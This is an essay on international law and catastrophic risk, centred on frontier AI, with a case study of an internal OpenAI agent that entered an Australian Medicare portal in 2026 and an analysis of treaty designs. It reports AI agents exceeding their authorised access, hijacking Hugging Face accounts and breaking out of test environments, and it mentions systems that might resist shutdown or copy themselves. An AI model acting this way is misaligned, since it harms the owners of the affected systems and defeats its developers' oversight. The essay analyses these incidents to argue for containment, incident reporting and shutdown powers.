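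No court has set a minimum probability, and multiplying the probability by the size of the loss is not a way to set one. A 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 8 billion people gives an expected loss of 80,000 deaths a year, 40 times the figure for the high-risk laboratory. An invented danger could outweigh most real hazards by the same calculation. A claimant should therefore first show that the danger is credible, by pointing to a mechanism that specialists take seriously and to signs of it in existing systems. If the evidence is good enough, a low probability does not remove the duty, because the International Law Commission's 2001 articles cover a low probability of disastrous harm.

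On this approach, the risk of extinction is harder to prove than the risk of a serious loss of control. A lawyer would do better to argue that AI agents may escape their developers' supervision and damage vital systems in other countries. The events of 2026 provide some evidence of that risk, and a duty to guard against it would require many of the same precautions as a duty to guard against extinction.

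### Whether precaution is a general principle

Druzin and colleagues have a respectable case for extending precaution beyond the environment. A World Trade Organization agreement on food safety lets governments act provisionally when the science is insufficient, and EU courts treat precaution as a general principle of EU law that also covers health and consumer safety.

They also cite legal authority against their own position. In 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The following year Arie Trouwborst, a scholar of environmental law, argued that the principle applied only to the environment. The International Court of Justice could have gone further in 2025 but called it only a guiding principle.

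Precaution may also permit regulation without requiring it. WTO judges have accepted that a government may in good faith follow a minority scientific opinion from respected sources. This would help a government defend its AI restrictions against a trade complaint, but it would not help a foreigner compel a government to regulate.

Opponents of regulation object to its cost. The American law professor John McGinnis argues that regulators should wait until they know more, because AI's benefits are certain while its existential danger is speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply that international law asks for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a chosen level of safety, and does not require the benefits to exceed the costs. They add that Cass Sunstein, a critic of precaution whom opponents often cite, makes an exception for catastrophes that nobody can assign a probability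 to. This is a good argument against doing nothing, but it does not show which measures are worth adopting.

Their most demanding proposal would require developers to understand a model's possible harms fully before selling it, which probably no current developer could do. They concede that a reversed burden of proof lacks enough international support, and the International Court of Justice refused to infer one from the precautionary approach in *Pulp Mills*.

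Due diligence already forbids a state from ignoring plausible indications of risk, although the leading rulings on this concern the environment. The argument therefore does not depend on precaution being a general principle.

### The right to life at home and abroad

The argument from the right to life is sound within a state's own borders. The European Court's ruling on the Tyrnauz mudslides shows that a threat does not have to come from a person, so it should not matter whether an AI system acts on anyone's instructions. The state must assess a dangerous activity and regulate its licensing, operation, security and supervision. Human rights treaties oblige the state to control the company developing the AI system, though they do not bind the company directly. A resident of France could therefore use the argument to challenge weak French supervision of a French developer.

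The claim that the duty reaches people abroad is the weakest part of the argument. Druzin and colleagues rely mainly on the Inter-American Court's 2017 opinion and think the same principle clearly covers AI. But the European Court took the opposite view of emissions in *Duarte Agostinho*, and a danger from AI could affect just as many people.

The problem is worse because the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. The United States is not a party to the American Convention and denies that the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights applies abroad. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is also customary law, which binds every state. Their argument is persuasive where officials kill people unlawfully, but it is much harder to show that states generally accept a duty to protect people abroad from a private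 company.

The conclusion is therefore too broad. A state with frontier developers probably owes its residents a duty to regulate catastrophic AI risks. The harm prevention rule is a better basis for protecting people elsewhere, because a state owes that duty to other states whether or not it has jurisdiction over the victims. The rule also binds both the United States and China.

### Harm that crosses a border as data

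No court has settled how much of the harm from software the harm prevention rule covers. The Commission's 2001 articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. If an AI agent disabled a foreign reactor's cooling system, the damage would be physical, but the cause would have crossed the border as data. A claimant could argue that physical damage is enough. The respondent could argue that the Commission had in mind hazards like factories and dams, where the danger itself crosses the border physically.

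Copying files from a foreign government's server causes no physical harm, so the articles almost certainly do not cover it. A claimant would have to rely on the older version of the duty, from *Corfu Channel*, which forbids a state to knowingly allow "acts contrary to the rights of other States" on its territory. That version is not limited to physical harm, but it applies only if the state knew of the acts.

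States disagree about how this duty applies to computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. A later group explained in 2021 that a state counts as knowing about such an act if it is "aware or has been notified in good faith" of it. The state should then take feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the activity, but need not monitor everything on its networks. According to UNIDIR, governments still differ on whether the duty is binding, how much they must do, how much they must know and how serious the harm must be.

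The better view is that the customary duty applies online. Governments cannot cancel an existing customary rule by also adopting a voluntary norm on the same subject, and the *Corfu Channel* judgment made no exception for particular technologies. But a claimant should expect the respondent state to deny that the duty applies, and those who consider it voluntary online can point to the wording that the experts chose.

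The experts' wording fits runaway AI badly because they had in mind someone who uses computers to commit an internationally wrongful act, which normally only states can commit. A company whose AI agent accidentally breaks into a ministry's computers in another country may have broken that country's law without breaking international law. A claim over such a break-in would fit the broader *Corfu Channel* wording better.

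### Whether a breach of sovereignty needs intent

A state can also violate another state's sovereignty by its own acts. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, recognises two forms of violation: infringing a state's territorial integrity, and interfering with or taking over functions that belong to its government. Some states, including the United Kingdom, deny that sovereignty creates a separate rule for cyber operations.

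In *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem assumes that the rule exists and asks whether violating it requires intent. Suppose a government uses an AI model to defend its networks, and the model attacks systems in another country without its operators' knowledge. If a violation requires intent, the government might not be responsible.

The general law of state responsibility does not itself require intent. Whether intent matters depends on the rule that a state has allegedly broken. There is little practice on accidental breaches of sovereignty by machines. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that lawyers should look at effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability, because nobody can reliably reconstruct why an opaque system acted as it did. On this view, a state that deploys such a system without adequate testing or supervision is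 responsible for the predictable results.

Marques relies partly on a 1986 judgment in which the International Court of Justice identified armed attacks by their "scale and effects". The analogy is imperfect, since most intrusions into computer systems are nothing like armed attacks. But judging by scale and effects is sensible, because requiring intent would reward governments for delegating decisions to systems they do not understand.

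Intent matters here only if the AI system's conduct counts as the state's own. Whatever anyone intended, the conduct of a private company's AI agent is not a violation of sovereignty by the state where the company is based unless one of the ordinary grounds for attribution applies. Otherwise, that state would have to answer instead for its failure to supervise the company.

### The Australian health portal

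The agent that entered the Australian website was an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI had asked it to research health spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then found a weakness in the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal with aggregate figures on spending and drug subsidies. (Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system.)

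The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept its access. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, described the information as "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since been made public.

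ABC News dates the intrusion to 18 July. The tabled documents date it to 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Hall's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* also gives the June date.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs |
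| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that receives security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, find the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the intrusion |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
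| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the intrusion in New York |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the intrusion, then waited at least 29 more before telling Australia. Albanese called both the delay and how OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for accessing government websites without authorisation and for how it responded. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June.

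OpenAI was best placed to prevent the intrusion, because it chose the model, the task and the conditions of the test. Australia could have repaired the portal. Marles said the data was "not sitting behind a particularly high fence". An Australian inquiry is examining why the country's security agencies did not notice the agent. The US government could have required developers to contain and monitor agents during internal tests.

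There is no public evidence of when the US government learned about the portal, but there is evidence of what it could have foreseen. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American technology company. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls this the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified from its models. The incident was public by 23 July, when the FBI declined to comment on it for *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). From then on, the US government could not plausibly say that such an intrusion was unforeseeable.

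That was five weeks after the agent entered the Australian portal. OpenAI itself had earlier warnings. Its agents were hijacking Hugging Face accounts and probing the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company also failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their testing environments. But when a company knows something, its government does not automatically know it too.

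### Australia's claim under both tests

If Australia made a claim against the United States under the harm prevention rule, it could show control fairly easily. This is because the United States can regulate an American company's research even if some of the computers are in other countries.

Australia would have more difficulty proving harm. The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems, but nobody lost personal information and the effects were not physical. A court would probably not consider this significant harm. Australia would do better to complain about the wider activity of testing highly capable agents with internet access and without the usual safeguards. An agent that can enter a statistics portal might next enter a system that hospitals need to treat patients.

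The UN experts' 2021 wording would also require Australia to show that the United States was aware of the activity or had received notice of it. Australia could argue instead that the United States should have known, since the International Court of Justice expects states to seek the scientific information they need about climate change. The International Law Commission's study has not yet established whether the same expectation applies to AI.

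On measures, Australia could point out that the United States had no binding federal rule on how developers must contain agents during internal tests. Druzin and colleagues also note that the Trump administration revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI. The United States could answer that few governments regulated internal tests in June 2026, so a reasonable state in its position might not have regulated them either. This answer would have been weaker after July. On notice, a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received, but it can be at fault for never requiring companies to report.

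An individual Australian would have an even weaker claim under human rights law. The intrusion threatened nobody's life, and without exposed personal records there is no obvious victim of a privacy breach. The claimant would also be outside US territory, and no international human rights court has jurisdiction over the United States. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights accepts individual petitions against the country under the 1948 American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, but it can only make recommendations.

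The table separates OpenAI's conduct from that of the United States. The company's account is evidence of what its agent did, but its apology is not an admission by the government.

| Element | OpenAI | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Ran the agent and set the conditions of the test | Had the power to regulate the company |
| Attribution | Acted as a private company | No sign that the intrusion was the state's own act |
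| Harm | Real but limited | Probably not significant, unless Australia relies on the wider risk |
| Knowledge | Had warning signs before July and a record of the intrusion by 12 August | Not shown for June; the general risk was public by 23 July |
| Measures | Failed to contain the agent or detect the intrusion promptly | Arguable, because no binding federal rule covered such tests |
| Notice | Late and badly addressed | No breach shown without knowledge, though it could have required reporting |
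| Human rights | No direct treaty duties | Probably no breach, because the harm was too slight and jurisdiction is doubtful |

Australia would therefore probably lose a claim about the June intrusion. It would have a better claim if an American company's agent did the same thing in 2027 and the United States had still not introduced any rules.

OpenAI's own liability depends mainly on national law. Albanese promised "legal consequences", and the Australian inquiry is considering whether prosecutors could charge the company. Hall notes that no one has yet gone to court over this kind of hacking by an autonomous agent. A court would have to decide how offences written for human intruders apply to a company that did not ask for the intrusion. Hall quotes Rajesh Veeraraghavan of Georgetown University, who thinks OpenAI should be responsible even if its intent is unclear.

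### What diligence would require of a state that hosts developers

No court has said what due diligence requires for frontier AI. But the general standard rises with a state's capability and the seriousness of the risk, so it should be higher for the United States or China than for a country that only hosts a data centre. The European Court's list of what a state must regulate in a dangerous activity, from licensing to supervision, is a reasonable guide to what due diligence would cover, and it suggests four measures for AI.

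A host state should require developers to test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. This would not have been enough in the Australian case, because a test of an unreleased OpenAI model caused the harm. The rules therefore need to cover training and internal testing too. They could require developers to keep agents off the open internet unless a test needs it, record what the agents do, and have someone review the records while the test is running. OpenAI found the June intrusion only through a retrospective search, and it is now checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

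The state should also make incident reporting compulsory. Its duty to prevent harm depends on what it knows, so without compulsory reporting it may never learn enough for the duty to apply, and governments would have a reason not to ask. California already requires large developers to report serious safety incidents, but a national government needs the information as well. The deadline should run from the discovery of an incident, not from the end of the investigation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian parliament in October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that the company would support mandatory reporting. A representative of Anthropic, a competitor, told the same inquiry that it would have notified the government within days.

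The host government should then notify an affected state through an official channel. There is some precedent for this. In 2001 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a British nuclear fuel plant. A first notice about an AI incident could state which systems were affected, what the agent may have reached and whether it still has access. Both governments would have to keep technical details confidential until engineers had fixed the weakness.

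Affected states have responsibilities too. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to find OpenAI's email, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days. Each government should therefore give others a contact point that is staffed around the clock and can reach senior officials quickly.

Finally, the host state needs the legal authority and the technical means to halt a test, a training run or a released model. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to set up a way to shut a model down before they began training it. The EU's AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure for high-risk systems, where appropriate. Druzin and colleagues warn that a very capable system might resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, so officials should not wait for proof that a system has escaped. The law could let them order a short pause on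 credible evidence, such as a model breaking out of a test environment, and require an independent review before they extend it.

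## Choosing the kind of instrument

The duty of due diligence does not specify how many hours a state has to report an accident or which office should receive the report. Governments that want those details have to write them into a more specific instrument. They can choose among six main kinds, and the choice largely determines which states the commitment will bind and how soon.

| Instrument | Which states it binds | Example and time taken |
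|---|---|---|
| Narrow treaty | Those that join | Nuclear accident notification: six months from the accident to entry into force |
| Framework convention with protocols | Those that join, protocol by protocol | Ban on blinding lasers: 15 years from the convention to the protocol, then almost three more to entry into force |
| Opt-out regulations | Every party that does not object in time | Health regulations: three years and eight months from the first proposed amendments to entry into force |
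| Security Council resolution | All UN members | Resolution 1540: seven months from proposal to adoption, with immediate effect |
| Soft law and technical standards | None directly | Money-laundering standards: less than a year from the creation of the body to its first recommendations |
| One jurisdiction's law | No other state, but it binds foreign companies that want access to the market | EU AI Act: just over three years from proposal to entry into force, and another year before its rules on general-purpose models applied |

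### A narrow treaty after a shock

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. That summer, governments negotiated two treaties at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna and adopted both on 26 September. The convention on early notification entered into force on 27 October, and the convention on assistance entered into force the following February.

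Under the first convention, a state must "forthwith" notify countries that an accident may affect, either directly or through the IAEA. It must then supply details such as the time, the place, the likely cause and the weather. Under the second, a state can ask others for help after an accident. They must reply promptly, but do not have to send anything.

Governments moved quickly partly because the two conventions required little of them. Neither convention regulates how a state builds or runs a reactor, and there was no treaty on that subject until 1994. Each convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force. The negotiators could also start from non-binding guidelines that the IAEA had published on both subjects in the two years before the accident. Officials who expect a disaster should therefore have a draft ready, since political interest may last only a few months.

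A treaty made this way tends to fit the disaster that prompted it. The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, which states may report voluntarily. It also applies only if a release could be "of radiological safety significance" to another state. The government responsible for the release judges this first, and it has the most reason to keep quiet. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant was the source, and no government gave notice. Levels in most of Europe were too low to harm anyone, so a breach would have been hard to prove even if Russia had admitted the release. A numerical threshold would have left less room for argument. Adding one now would require a conference and a two-thirds majority of the parties, and the resulting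 protocol would bind only the states that accepted it.

The notification convention also puts the duty to notify on the state where the accident happens, although Sweden, not the Soviet Union, raised the alarm about Chernobyl in 1986. Dasgupta and Gupta (2025), in *Duty to Notify an Impending Disaster on Earth and in Outer Space*, argue that any state that knows of an impending disaster should have to warn the others, for example when its instruments detect signs of an earthquake across the border. They concede that no comprehensive treaty requires this and call it an emerging norm. A claimant therefore could not safely rely on it, though the drafters of a new agreement could include it in a single clause.

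A narrow treaty can exist alongside the general duty. Dasgupta and Gupta note that after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada based its claim on both a 1972 treaty about space objects and general international law.

### A framework convention with later protocols

A framework convention is a treaty that fixes aims, principles and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. It works in stages:

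1. States ratify a convention with few demanding duties, which makes it easier for cautious governments to join.
2. The parties meet regularly, exchange information and review the science.
3. When enough of them agree that they need specific duties, they negotiate a protocol.
4. The protocol is a separate treaty, so it binds only the parties that also accept it.

The ozone and climate treaties followed this pattern, but the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980 shows more clearly how it can work and how it can stall. In 1995 its parties added a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before armies widely used them. In 2014 they began to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, but they had still not agreed on a protocol by the end of 2025. Rhodes and Kemp blame the delay on a lack of interest among the great powers and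 add that the convention cannot enforce its decisions. Several major armies also want autonomous weapons, whereas none depended on blinding lasers. Because the parties decide by consensus, one government can block a text.

A treaty can stay weak for decades if countries fail to agree on a protocol it needs. The 1972 ban on biological weapons has no inspection system. Its parties spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add one, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

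Critics can fairly say that an empty framework lets governments claim to be acting while they put off every difficult decision. Its defenders can answer that regular meetings keep officials and scientists in contact until political opinion changes. This contact is somewhat useful against a danger that builds up over decades, but much less so against one that may arrive before the second protocol is adopted. States can reduce the risk of delay by adopting the first protocols along with the convention. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons came with three protocols and required every party to accept at least two.

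### Regulations that bind unless a state objects

The constitution of the World Health Organization allows its assembly of member states to make regulations on certain subjects, including the international spread of disease. These regulations bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline. A government therefore consents by doing nothing, whereas it must act to join an ordinary treaty.

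The main example is the International Health Regulations, which states last rewrote in 2005. National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report of disease. If the event may be an international emergency, they then have 24 hours to notify the WHO. A warning can therefore lawfully take three days after the report reaches the capital, plus any delay in the district where the outbreak began. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports. If it asks a government to confirm one, the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* argued in 2006 that this gives states less reason to hide an outbreak, because the WHO will probably hear about it anyway.

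States still report outbreaks late. Local delays at the start of COVID-19 set back the global response by several weeks, according to *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes the health regime as an exchange in which states report outbreaks early and others in return limit their restrictions on travel and commerce. States report late partly because others do not limit their restrictions as agreed. By 3 April 2020, 96 countries had imposed border measures. During an earlier Ebola outbreak, over 30% of governments went against the WHO's travel recommendations, according to research cited in *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel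 from southern Africa within days. A health minister who expects the same treatment has a reason to wait for another test before reporting, and the WHO cannot penalise states either for reporting late or for restricting travel against its advice.

An opt-out instrument can change quickly once states agree on a text. The assembly adopted amendments to the Regulations on 1 June 2024, and they entered into force on 19 September 2025. They create a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency", require each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations, and set up a committee of states to discuss implementation. Shideed and Barragán Montes, in *Update from the World Health Organization*, count 184 of the 197 parties as bound by the amended text.

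Eleven states initially rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations, seven of them because their own law required parliament to approve first. Germany was one of the seven, since its constitution required ratifying legislation, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*. To speed up future changes, an earlier reform had cut the time for objections from 18 months to 10. This left some parliaments too little time to approve the amendments, so more states rejected them.

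The American objection was political. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) wrongly says that the new text would let the WHO order global lockdowns. The WHO's recommendations remain non-binding, and the Regulations preserve each state's right to make its own health laws. A fairer complaint is that silence is weak consent, because a country can acquire new duties without a vote by its legislature. The right to object answers this complaint, provided that governments have time to use it. A state that rejects an amendment remains bound by the version it accepted before, including the 24-hour duty.

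### The Pandemic Agreement

The WHO's members chose an ordinary treaty for the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025 after more than three years of talks. It cannot enter into force until 60 states ratify it (South Centre, 2025). In December 2026 it bound no states because it was not yet open for signature. Members had agreed to first adopt an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them.

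African governments want countries that hand over samples and genetic data to be assured of vaccines, tests and treatments in return. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes their proposal, under which the material and data would stay with countries or regional bodies. A manufacturer would have to accept an access agreement and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using them. European countries with large drug industries reply that compulsory sharing could discourage research. Some also argue that manufacturers can find genetic sequences elsewhere, which would weaken the bargaining position of countries that share samples. Pakistan responds that finding data somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it.

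In May 2026 the assembly extended the talks for up to a year. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, told AFP that the agreement might not enter into force for two to three years (Free Malaysia Today, *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty*, 2026). The negotiators met again in November, and the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The negotiators still aim to present the annex in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

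The 2024 amendments took effect quickly partly because negotiators had removed or softened the most expensive proposals, so their speed alone does not show that the opt-out method is better. Developing countries, for example, had asked for a new fund and received a mechanism to coordinate existing money. An opt-out rule shortens the wait for consent, but it does not resolve disagreements about who pays.

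The Pandemic Agreement resembles a framework convention in leaving its hardest question for later, but it lacks the main advantage of that approach. A framework convention can take effect while states are still negotiating its protocol, whereas the Pandemic Agreement can't take effect until states agree on its annex. Developing countries have a good reason to accept the delay, since rich states might lose interest in sharing vaccines once they had the rest of the agreement. South Africa's delegate told the assembly that "a hollow annex is worse than no annex". Drafters who make one part of a treaty depend on another should still expect the slowest negotiation to delay both.

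An international body can use the opt-out method only if states have already given it the power to do so. The UN agencies for shipping and civil aviation have similar procedures. No international body has this power over advanced AI, so governments would first need to create it through a conventional treaty.

### A Security Council resolution

In early 2004 the public learned that a network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Existing treaties dealt mainly with what states did and only partly covered private traffickers. The United States had proposed a Security Council resolution in September 2003, and the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004.

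The resolution forbids states to support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires every state to pass and enforce "appropriate effective" laws against such activity, and to control the relevant materials, its borders and its exports. States could not opt out, and the duties do not expire. Townley (2018), in *The Rise of Risk in International Law*, sees the Council's demands on proliferation as part of a wider trend towards legal duties that arise from a risk, before any harm occurs.

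Several governments, including India and Pakistan, objected that the Security Council was acting as a legislature. The UN Charter gives the Council the job of responding to threats to peace, which the critics took to mean dealing with particular crises, not writing permanent laws for every country. Only 15 states sit on the Council, so most of the states bound by the resolution had no vote on it.

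Supporters of the resolution could reply that the Charter lets the Council decide what counts as a threat and does not limit threats to a single country or event. They could add that the resolution leaves each state to choose its own laws and does not alter rights under existing weapons treaties. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted in favour despite its objections, and most states have since reported on how they carry out the resolution. That practice makes the legal objection hard to sustain. The complaint about representation remains a good reason to reserve this instrument for urgent gaps that a treaty could not fill in time.

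The resolution has been weaker than its legal force suggests. It does not define "appropriate effective" laws, many states missed the six-month deadline for their first reports, and some poor countries lack the customs officers and laboratories that the controls require. The Council can change the text with a new resolution, but any permanent member can veto it.

The veto is the larger obstacle for other dangers. In December 2021, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have treated climate change as a security issue, although 12 of the Security Council's 15 members supported it. Since the United States and China both have vetoes, the Council could hardly impose rules on frontier AI that either of them opposed.

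### Soft law and technical standards

Governments can often agree on non-binding texts in months, because nobody has to ratify them. The difficulty is getting anyone to follow them.

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments created in 1989, found an effective way to get countries to follow its recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing without a treaty. Its experts assess how well each country applies them, and it publishes lists of countries with serious shortcomings. Banks treat a listed country as a riskier place to do business. Pakistan was on the "grey list" from June 2018 to October 2022 and completed 34 required actions, including changes to its laws, to get off. But the people most affected have limited influence over the rules, since about 40 members write recommendations that more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply.

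Most soft law has no such backing. Banks will not fear a declaration on laboratory safety, so its drafters have to find another group that will act on it, such as insurers, research funders or buyers.

Technical standards are more detailed and usually come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, where national standards institutes vote and company engineers do much of the drafting. A standard becomes compulsory when a regulator writes it into a licence or a buyer writes it into a contract. It can also help prove a breach of due diligence. For example, an internationally accepted containment standard would have strengthened the claim about the high-risk laboratory.

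The drafters of a standard may leave out the hardest questions because industry resists or because nobody yet knows how to measure the answer. A company can then be certified for good record-keeping while its model remains dangerous. Rhodes and Kemp note that the standards organisation would have no mandate to address catastrophic uses of AI on its own.

### One jurisdiction's law with effects abroad

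A jurisdiction with a large market can set rules for foreign companies without asking their governments. The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It can also apply to a foreign provider if its system's output is used in the EU. Most providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market.

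The strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also adjust the computing threshold on its own, but most other changes need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member governments.

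People elsewhere may benefit, because a company that makes a model safer for Europe will often sell the same version everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". But the Act was written to protect people in the EU, and it exempts military uses. Its duties also depend largely on access to the EU market. A model that a company tests and uses only at home may fall outside them, and the OpenAI agent that entered the Australian portal was an internal model. A company can also stay out of Europe.

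Other governments object that the EU is regulating their companies without their consent. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the United States was troubled by foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. President Trump later threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The EU can answer that it applies the same rules to European companies, and that any state may set conditions for selling to its public. This answer is legally sound, but it will not stop a government that is willing to retaliate.

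The EU has retreated under such pressure before. In 2012 it began charging airlines for the emissions of entire flights to and from its airports, including the parts over other countries. The EU's highest court had approved the scheme, but China told its airlines not to take part, and Congress authorised the US government to forbid American airlines from complying. The EU suspended the charge for intercontinental flights before the first payments were due. In 2016, states agreed on a weaker worldwide scheme through the UN's civil aviation agency. The EU law failed in its original form, but it gave other governments a reason to negotiate.

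Only a few jurisdictions can use this method. If Samoa set strict conditions for AI models, most developers would simply not sell there.

### Matching the instrument to the danger

For a sudden accident, such as a reactor fire or a virus escaping from a laboratory, governments need fast warnings and help. They should use opt-out regulations if a suitable international body exists, and otherwise a narrow treaty that sets a low threshold for reporting and a deadline in hours. The instrument should protect states that report promptly, or fear of travel and trade restrictions will delay the warning. It will do little to prevent accidents, so governments also need national licensing rules and technical standards.

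A framework convention suits risks that build up slowly, such as those from greenhouse gases or nitrogen pollution. The science and the costs will change over decades, so states need a regular way to tighten their commitments. They should adopt the first binding protocol along with the convention, because they may never agree on one later.

A technology race is the hardest case, because each government fears that its restraint will help a rival. At first, including the few leading states matters more than universal membership, so the best aim is a narrow treaty among them. Verifiable rules are more useful than broad principles. While the states negotiate, technical standards can provide common tests, and a jurisdiction with a large market can require developers to apply those tests before selling an AI model there. A framework convention alone is likely to be too slow, and the Security Council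 cannot act if one of the racing states has a veto.

When one state could cause the danger alone, an instrument it can decline to join may achieve nothing. If the likely culprits are private groups within states, a Security Council resolution like 1540 comes closest to covering every country. If the likely culprit is a government, for example one planning solar geoengineering, the Council can help only if no permanent member protects that government. If one does, other states would have to rely on the harm prevention rule and whatever economic pressure they could apply together. They would do better to agree on that pressure before the project started.

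## Writing treaty terms that states will accept and keep

A treaty that reduces a shared danger also benefits states that refuse to join it. The temptation to free ride is the main reason governments stay out of treaties that would leave everyone better off.

The economist Scott Barrett has done the most to explain which treaties can last. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no outside authority can enforce a treaty between states, so an agreement lasts only if no member gains by leaving it. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) simplifies the problem into a game that can be solved by hand.

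### Why the treaty stops at four members

Suppose that 100 identical countries face the same danger. Each country that acts against it spends 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. If all of them act, each receives 300 and spends 10, for a net gain of 290. But a country's own action adds only 3 to its own benefit, so it always does better by 7 if it leaves the work to others. If the other 99 act, for example, it gets 297 by doing nothing. Without a treaty, no country acts and each gets 0.

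Now suppose some countries sign a treaty and decide together whether to act, based on what is best for the members as a group.

| Members that act | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 100 | 290 | No outsiders |

In a treaty with three members, each would lose 1 by acting, so they would agree not to act. With four members, each would gain 2 by acting. If one of the four left, the other three would stop acting and the leaver would get 0, so it stays. A fifth country gets 12 outside the treaty and would get only 5 inside it, so it does not join. The stable treaty therefore has four members and produces a total gain of 1,160 for the world, 4% of the 29,000 available.

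The number of members equals the cost of acting divided by the benefit, rounded up to the next whole number. Here that is 10/3, which gives four members. If acting cost 298 instead of 10, all 100 countries would join, because 99 members would lose by acting without the last one. But each country would then gain only 2. Barrett concludes that treaties attract full participation most easily when countries gain least from it.

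Punishing members who cheat does not raise the limit of four members. In a version of Barrett's model where countries play repeatedly, they can respond to cheating by stopping their own action for a while. With 100 members, the other 99 would have to give up nearly all of their own gain of 290 to punish a country that had saved 7, so nobody would believe the threat. The largest group that can make it credibly has four members. In another version, Barrett assumes that every state keeps its treaty promises, and the limit is still four. Drafters who concentrate on penalties for members are therefore working on an easier problem than getting states to join, since a state that dislikes the penalties can stay out.

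### How thresholds and trade restrictions change the result

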